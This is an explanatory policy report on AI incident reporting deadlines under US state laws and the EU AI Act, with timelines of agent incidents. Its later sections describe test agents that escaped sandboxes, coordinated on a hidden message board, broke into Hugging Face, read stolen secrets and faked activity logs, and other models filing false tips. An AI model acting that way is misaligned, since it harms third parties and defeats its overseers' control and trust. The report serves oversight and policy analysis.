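# AI incident reporting deadlines and the speed of AI harms

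## What an AI incident report is for and where the time goes

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority or another body after an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. California and the European Union already require such reports from some developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but an AI system may break into a company's servers or delete its records within minutes or hours. Whether a deadline measured in days helps in such cases depends on what the report is meant to achieve and how the time is spent between the first harmful action and the last repair.

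### Basic terms

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system has led to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that "did or could have caused harm". Events that could have caused harm but didn't are called near misses.

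The laws use narrower categories, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The EU AI Act makes companies report a "serious incident", meaning one that has already caused harm. The three US states use the term "critical safety incident", which also mostly requires harm but includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 computing operations.

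An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line so it can act toward a goal by itself. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A model update is a changed version that a developer swaps in for the old one, often for all users at once.

AI agents complicate the older vocabulary of cybersecurity because they can be the source of an incident as well as its target. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, from what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's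 term for advanced AI.) An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident at once.

The reporting window is the longest time a law allows between the trigger, which is the event that starts the window, and the report. Triggers vary widely. Under US securities rules, for instance, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Because the window starts at that determination, the disclosure can come weeks after the break-in.

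### The stages of an incident

In an invented case, a freight company uses an AI agent to tidy up its bookings. The agent runs on a model whose weights the developer has published, so the developer cannot see who is using it. At 21:00 on a Friday, the agent finds a password in a shared folder, logs in to a medical supplier's ordering system and starts canceling deliveries that it mistakes for duplicates. By 01:00 it has made 90% of the cancellations it will ever make. The time to harm, measured from the first harmful action until most of the damage is done, is four hours.

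| Stage | What happens | When | Hours since first harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | The agent cancels a delivery | Friday 21:00 | 0 |
| Detection | A hospital calls the supplier about a missing delivery | Monday 08:00 | 59 |
| Attribution | The supplier and the freight company trace the login to the agent and tell the developer | Tuesday 17:00 | 92 |
| Legal assessment | The developer's lawyers conclude that the law requires a report | Thursday 17:00 | 140 |
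| Report | The developer files it | Friday 17:00 | 164 |
| Action by the recipient | An official reads the report and alerts other freight companies | Monday 09:00 | 228 |
| Containment | The last companies with the same setup switch their agents off | Monday 12:00 | 231 |
| Recovery | The supplier finishes restoring the orders | Wednesday 17:00 | 284 |

Suppose the law allows 72 hours, starting when the lawyers reach their conclusion. The developer reports 24 hours after that, well within the deadline. Those 24 hours are the only part of the 284 that the deadline governs. Cutting the window from 72 hours to 24 would change nothing in this case. Even a window of zero would only bring the report forward to hour 140, 136 hours after most of the damage.

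An earlier trigger would save more time. If a 24-hour window began when the developer first heard of the incident, on Tuesday at 17:00, the report would be due at hour 116, and the lawyers would have to finish their work within the window. But a trigger based on the developer's knowledge can't shorten the 92 hours before the developer heard of the incident.

In one recent case, detection took far longer. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it came before detection, when a reporting window has no effect.

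Part of the delay comes from how companies monitor their systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast automated filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers that examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors that go through the accumulated logs from time to time. An incident that only the log review can catch goes undetected until the next review. Monitoring misses some incidents entirely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers failures in running a cloud service, so the share for harm to outsiders could be quite different. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that publishing a model's weights also makes it harder for the developer to observe incidents.

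Attribution means establishing which AI system caused the incident and whose system it was. A victim may see only a login from an unfamiliar address. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Outside researchers then identified further incidents, which Merken and Scarcella still described in mid-September as "alleged to involve OpenAI-linked agents". The think tank GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.

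Legal assessment can also be slow because the categories are hard to apply. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether the company had to.

After discovering an incident, companies sometimes lose weeks before reporting it. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. A short reporting deadline that started at discovery would have addressed this delay, but in the Philadelphia case it would have saved days at most.

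OpenAI sent its message to the Australian government's general public inbox. A report has no effect until someone at the receiving body reads it and acts on it. The law firm Freshfields summarizes draft EU guidance under which authorities must take appropriate measures within 7 days of a notification. An authority that used all 7 days could add more delay than a 72-hour reporting window does.

Containment means stopping the harmful activity from continuing or spreading. It comes near the end of the table because, in the example, an official had to reach companies that the developer could not identify, but it often happens much earlier. The freight company would presumably have cut off its own agent on Tuesday, as soon as it knew what had happened, without waiting for anybody's report. NIST, NSA and CISA separate containment from reporting in their voluntary practices. The "respond" stage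 covers shutting down undesired activity, and the agencies advise developers to build mechanisms in advance that can rapidly block or terminate an agent. The "report" stage covers notifying affected parties, the government and the public. For recovery, the agencies ask developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

### Four purposes of a report

A report could help to stop harm that is still going on. Reports for this purpose can be delayed the least, because the recipient has to get the report and act on it before the harm is done. The recipient also has to be able to do something the developer cannot do alone, such as reaching unknown users of a downloaded model or protecting a hospital. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that misuse of AI in developing biological weapons may need an urgent government response.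 The name of the system, what it is doing and a phone number may be enough, and a law can require these in an early notice, a short first report that the developer sends before the facts are settled.

Warning others at risk allows somewhat more time. The first victim's loss may be complete, but the same agent, stolen password or faulty update can still hurt the next one. For example, Atlantic Council's *Who’s afraid of the SEC* explains that US state data breach laws require that consumers be told so that they can take steps against identity theft. How much delay is tolerable depends on how fast the failure spreads. It could be hours for an attack that moves from one network to the next, and weeks for a flaw that few people run into. The warning also has to reach the people at risk, so a confidential filing that stays with a regulator does not serve this purpose.

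For accountability, accuracy matters more than speed. Developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists narrowing that gap among the benefits of incident reporting. An authority that wants to know whether a developer took reasonable care can wait weeks for the answer, provided that the logs are preserved and the company cannot stay silent. Fischer and Presta report that after Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Even a long deadline is useful here, because it prevents the company from choosing whether to disclose.

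Learning is the least time-sensitive of the four purposes. It aims to change how developers build, test or supervise their systems, which requires a complete report, the later document that gives the cause, extent, response and corrective measures. An investigation into causes can take months without losing its value, unless the same failure recurs in the meantime. Reports of near misses also serve this purpose. Hoefer argues that near misses can help show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

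These purposes can conflict. To learn from an incident, other developers need a candid account of which safeguards failed and when the engineers knew, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use that account against the company. GovAI therefore proposes testing safe harbor arrangements that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly.

So it seems that lawmakers should decide what a report is for before they set its deadline. Cybersecurity has had reporting duties for longer, and specialists there have long given this advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) advised governments to fix their goals before writing any requirement, because different goals call for different amounts of detail. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, makes the same point about timing, arguing that a report's deadline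 and contents should both depend on the decisions it is meant to inform. He blames the neglect of this question for the current confusion in the United States, where 22 federal agencies have cyber reporting requirements and only three accept another agency's form. AI reporting may be heading the same way, since Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether an AI incident report should explain what caused an event or only identify events worth investigating.

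### The dispute over days-long windows

Some people consider a reporting window of several days a clear defect when the harm unfolds within hours. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. As its title suggests, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would use reporting to counter threats to national security as well as to record them.

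Others hold that statutory reports are for oversight and that other channels should handle emergencies. Miller (2021) told a US House committee that cyber incident notification concerns an incident "that has already occurred" and serves to make such events more visible. He distinguished it from sharing information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, also treats the three activities in its title as separate channels that support one another. The US government has an emergency channel for cyberattacks, at least on paper. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a draft national response plan, covers help for the systems under attack, action against the attacker, intelligence support and the affected organization's own response. The arrangements for AI are less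 settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

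## Work out which deadline applies and when it starts

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California passed a reporting law that September. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, a developer could have to report a single incident under three state laws and two articles of the EU AI Act.

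Which deadlines apply depends on what the company makes. The state laws apply to a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of the required size, even if it never releases the model. A company that only uses such a model, like the freight company in the earlier example, has no duties under these laws. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and safety components in some products. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own frontier model could fall under both articles.

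### The three state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in full in the legislation database AGORA, gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That seems a little long, given that the legislators wrote that they wanted authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

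The law doesn't define discovery. An engineer might learn on Monday that an agent has injured someone, while the company's lawyers conclude only on Thursday that the event fits the legal category. The wording gives some support for Thursday, since the developer has to discover a critical safety incident, not just the facts behind it. But a state official could argue that the company discovered the incident once it had all the facts, even if its lawyers hadn't yet classified it.

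New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the window starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The section has no rule for when these dates differ. If developers could pick the later date, they could delay the deadline by delaying the determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger would matter only if they never made one. The earlier date is therefore safer to plan for, and probably what lawmakers intended.

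The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids this problem. It has the same 72-hour deadline, but only a reasonable belief starts it, so a formal determination has no effect. People can still dispute when the facts were sufficient for that belief, and whoever settles the dispute will have to work backward from logs and internal messages.

The Illinois law's incident reporting duty starts on January 1, 2027. The section on incident reports has no start date of its own, so the law's general start date applies. A reader of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, could easily conclude that reporting starts in 2028. The summary puts "beginning January 1, 2028" at the head of a long sentence about the core requirements, which includes incident reporting, and leaves incident reporting out of its list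 of duties that start in 2027. In the statute, the 2028 date applies only to the published safety framework and the independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, uses the date the same way.

All three states shorten the window to 24 hours once a developer discovers that a critical safety incident has put someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then notifies whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. An agent that is about to injure someone for the first time would therefore not trigger the 24-hour deadline, unless it had also deceived its developer in a particular way (see below).

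The California and New York laws also leave it unclear whether a 24-hour notice to the police replaces the ordinary report, because both make the ordinary duty "subject to" the urgent one. Morrison Foerster reads the Illinois law as requiring a separate notice. The safe course is to send both the notice and the report in all three states.

The three states require very little content in a report. Their reporting forms will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Illinois explicitly requires developers to report only the first three. The developer doesn't have to give the cause, the extent of the harm or any corrective measures. If it learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, but no state requires one.

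The reports are exempt from public records laws. Agencies can share them with other parts of government and will compile anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Missing the Illinois deadline carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's penalties as the same. The Illinois penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty but face no penalty. All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

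### The two EU duties

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* includes the 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments, which did not change the time limits. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its high-risk system, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

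Awareness is as vague as discovery, and it is also unclear whose awareness counts. The limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organization that uses the system) becomes aware, but the article doesn't explain when the deployer's knowledge is "applicable". If a hospital notices a serious incident on Monday and tells the provider on Friday, the provider may or may not have already lost four days.

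Unlike the states, the EU expects a complete report. A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete initial report but must complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. Engineers will often want to start changing the system long before day 15, which is another reason to report early.

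Article 73 has no start date of its own, so a provider has to check the Act's final provisions to see whether the article already applies to its type of system. Before the Omnibus, the European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date, but the Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Act's term for the most powerful ones) to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The article sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does, and companies can sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories have 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days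 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Those periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that knows of an attack but hasn't traced it to its own model doesn't yet face a deadline. For a company that hasn't signed the code, the only stated deadline is "without undue delay", though the AI Office could presumably use the code's time limits as a benchmark.

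| Law | Trigger | Window | Threshold | Recipient | Required content | Later amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Optional |
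| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notices as in California | As in California | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; 24-hour notices as in California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Optional |
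| EU AI Act, Article 73 (check start date) | A likely causal link (report immediately); awareness (outer limit) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | May be incomplete at first; investigation, risk assessment and corrective action follow | Complete report required after an incomplete one |
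| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (in force) | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Under the code, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

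### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose a frontier developer loses control of an agent, which seriously injures one person. On Monday, January 11, 2027, at 09:00, the developer's engineers learn facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that this has happened. On Thursday, January 14, at 09:00, a committee formally determines that the event was a critical safety incident. Nobody else is in danger. To bring in all five sets of rules, assume also that Article 73 already applies, that the agent is part of a high-risk system, and that the developer has signed the code of practice.

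| Law | Latest filing time, counting from Monday's facts | Latest filing time, counting from Thursday's determination |
|---|---|---|
| California | Tuesday, January 26 | Friday, January 29 |
| New York | Thursday, January 14, 09:00 | Sunday, January 17, 09:00 |
| Illinois | Thursday, January 14, 09:00 | Not available |
| EU, Article 73 | Tuesday, January 26, or sooner | Friday, January 29, or sooner |
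| EU, Article 55 with the code | Tuesday, January 26, or sooner | Friday, January 29, or sooner |

For deadlines set in days, the table gives only a date. A developer that files by 09:00 on that date avoids any argument about when the day ends. New York and Illinois set their deadlines in hours, and their reporting sections make no exception for weekends.

In Illinois, the report is due when the committee reaches its decision, so a company that waits for the decision before drafting would already be late. The same is true in New York on the stricter reading, but the looser one gives the company until Sunday. California's two dates are three days apart, so the meaning of "discovering" matters less there. It would matter far more if the committee took a month.

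The EU dates need the most care. If Monday's facts already made a causal link reasonably likely, Article 73 requires the report immediately, not by January 26. If the link became reasonably likely only on Thursday, the report is due on Thursday. The 15-day limit only helps a provider that knows about the injury but can't yet connect it to its system. Under Article 55, a company that meets the code's limit could still be accused of undue delay.

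Small changes to the facts move the deadlines a good deal. If the injured person had died, the outer limit for both EU duties would be January 21, counting from Monday. If the agent had instead caused a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, that limit would be Wednesday, January 13, which is earlier than the end of any of the 72-hour windows. The code would require a report of a serious cybersecurity breach by Saturday, January 16. If the engineers had seen on Monday that the agent was likely to injure someone else, the states would require a notice to a suitable authority by 09:00 on Tuesday.

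On the original facts, a developer that files everywhere by 09:00 on Thursday meets every numerical limit, however the rules are read. It would have to file without the committee's decision, but this seems feasible because the states require so little content.

### Events below the threshold

None of these dates matter if the event falls outside the legal category. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the New York version is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. There are four kinds:

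- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

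A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

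These thresholds are high. If nobody was hurt, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights in any of the three states, even if the model were the most capable in the world. An agent that destroyed $900 million of property would probably not trigger a report either, though a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized even though the damage fell short of the limit.

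California has already applied the definition to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

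The deception category seems the closest fit, because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception may not apply. But the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it did.

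On the state's reading, the 15-day deadline never started. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have produced a report either, because they depend on the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot easily check, because a company with nothing to report looks the same as one hiding a reportable incident.

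A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that lawmakers had designed SB 53 so they could update it as threats evolve. But the law's required annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the legislature would have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident separately.

The EU's threshold is lower but less clear. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. DLA Piper reports that industry has criticized it because the AI Act leaves many of its terms undefined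 or vague.

Experts disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach qualified as a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report it but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in the future. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach because it led to none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code's 5-day limit implies the same, but the guidelines aren't binding and the code is voluntary.

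OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about their agents' intrusions, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. So an authority with investigative powers can pursue an incident while experts still dispute whether the company had to report it.

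The uncertainty also makes it hard to say whether a report is late. In May 2026, autonomous agents hijacked a German wiki, and Reuters later tied the incident to OpenAI. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU. Compliance consultant Hennis (2026) placed the wiki incident below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. A day later, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, he questioned whether OpenAI had needed to file at all. If OpenAI had no duty to report, no deadline applied and the report could not be late. If it did, the Act itself required only that it report without undue delay, and the public has no obvious date from which to count.

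OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv, too, considers the law unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Filing seems the better choice for a provider that is unsure, since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

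### The White House demand and OpenAI's own framework

Two further expectations apply below the statutory thresholds. On October 9, 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Axios that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement. The task force was responding to Anthropic, which had just told the government about several incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model under test had submitted through the State Department's public website.

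The statement doesn't define an incident, specify what triggers a report, or set a deadline in hours. In Anthropic's case, the task force wanted disclosure to the affected organizations and the public, but it didn't name a recipient for reports in general. Curi and colleagues note that it was unclear how the government would enforce the demand or penalize companies that ignored it. However, the statement covers far more than any of the laws do. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and they would fall far short of what any state treats as a critical safety incident.

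A company could meet every statutory deadline and still be late by this standard. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. That may well have met California's 15-day deadline, had the law applied, but the task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A developer that wants to satisfy the White House should probably contact the affected organization on the day of discovery and work out the legal classification later.

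OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI published six reports with it on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. This reporting is too slow to warn anyone about an agent that is still active, and OpenAI decides which behavior to include.

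A voluntary timetable can become binding, though. California requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that wrote its own reporting deadlines into that framework would be legally required to meet them, even if they were much shorter than 15 days.

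## Time the harm from autonomous agents

The best-documented case of harm from autonomous agents is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published a reconstruction, and outside researchers have studied the agents' messages and reasoning. The accounts overlap enough that readers can check them against each other.

### Build a timeline from the record

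In OpenAI's hacking test, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages in a shared internal system, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find something that would help them pass.

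The report ends with a long table of events, most of them timed to the minute. Before calculating anything from a table like this, it helps to settle a few things:

- Put every event on one clock. OpenAI uses UTC, so the times below do too.
- Follow one victim at a time. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and misused accounts at other companies, on different dates.
- Choose the first harmful action. Here it is the moment when a Hugging Face production server (one that runs the live service) first exposed internal data to an agent.
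- Note how exact each time is. If a source gives only the day, the gap is a range.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours since first exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the outside internet | July 8, 00:06 | −76.5 |
| A Hugging Face production server first exposes data | July 11, 04:38 | 0 |
| An agent first runs a command on such a server | July 11, 16:07 | 11.5 |
| Agents have administrative access to several clusters (groups of servers) | July 12, by about 05:00 | About 24 |
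| Activity at Hugging Face ends | July 13, about 14:14 | About 58 |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | July 16 | 115 to 139 |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 | 199 |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | July 19, 17:37 | 205 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | July 20 | 211 to 235 |
| OpenAI discloses its role | July 21 | 235 to 259 |

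OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code on one server to administrative access across several clusters "in under 13 hours", which puts the end of that step at about 05:00 on July 12 at the latest. OpenAI gives only the day on which the activity ended. 14:14 is the time of the last action Hugging Face could recover, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

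### Calculate the gaps

OpenAI's alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the first exposure. The agents were active at Hugging Face for the first 2 days and 10 hours of that period. For the remaining 5 days and 22 hours, the break-in was over and the company whose agents had carried it out didn't know about it.

OpenAI moved much faster after the alert. It began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public the day after that. But within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, agents inside OpenAI's own systems had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Two hours after that, still before OpenAI began stopping the runs, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

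The time to harm is harder to measure, because it depends on when most of the damage is judged to have been done. If the damage is loss of control over the servers, most of it had happened about 24 hours after the first exposure. If it is loss of private material, the time is longer, because the agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on July 13, 44 hours after the first exposure. So the time to harm was between one and two days. The lower figure seems better for setting a deadline, because an attacker with administrative access can take most of what remains at any time.

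The attack also sped up. Agents had been on the internet for three days before a Hugging Face server exposed anything. Once one agent had shown that the attack was possible, others quickly joined in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% on July 11. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with the safety organization Redwood Research. An intervention during the first three days would have prevented the whole break-in, but an equally fast one on the evening of July 11 would have come too late to stop much of it.

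### Who noticed what

In the freight company example, detection and attribution came before containment, but at Hugging Face containment came first. The company cut the agents off on July 13 without any help from the developer, almost six days before OpenAI's alert.

Sources disagree on when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, puts detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. A careful timeline would give a range from July 11 to July 13. Slow weekend alerts may have been part of the problem. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder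 within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's investigators also lost time when they tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked the requests, which the investigators hadn't expected. They switched to a model with published weights that they ran on their own hardware, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

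Even so, they could not tell whose agents had attacked them. The July 16 notice stated that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.)

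The July 19 alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the break-in and had come across the address of an OpenAI system in its investigation. Attribution therefore required evidence from both companies and some luck. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19, OpenAI might not have known about the break-in until Hugging Face traced it back to OpenAI.

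Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face. That is roughly right counting from the break-in, but the delay was between 12 and 36 hours counting from the alert.

### Three earlier signals

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 19. Three of them came before Hugging Face lost any data.

On May 26, 45 days before the first exposure, agents in a training run used the shared internal system to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. OpenAI's report describes no response to this.

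On June 27, two weeks before the first exposure, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the shared system as a message board and a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The third signal was an outage late on July 4, caused by the agents' heavy use of the shared system. An alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the system. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and told the software's maker about it. Tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents were back on the internet by another route, and just over three days later they had data from Hugging Face.

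On July 5, the responders acted competently on the problem they thought they had, a compromised server. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that there was a message board or why it mattered. The company now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It plans to define which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a run.

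These signals make it hard to give a single time for detection. If detection means that someone noticed something wrong, OpenAI detected the problem 45 days before any harm to Hugging Face. If it means noticing that another company was under attack, detection came on July 20, nine days after the harm began. The alert on July 19 falls between the two. Anyone who quotes a detection time should say which of these it is, since a reporting window that starts at "awareness" could in principle start at any of them. (Whether there was anything to report in law is a separate question, which turns on the thresholds described earlier.)

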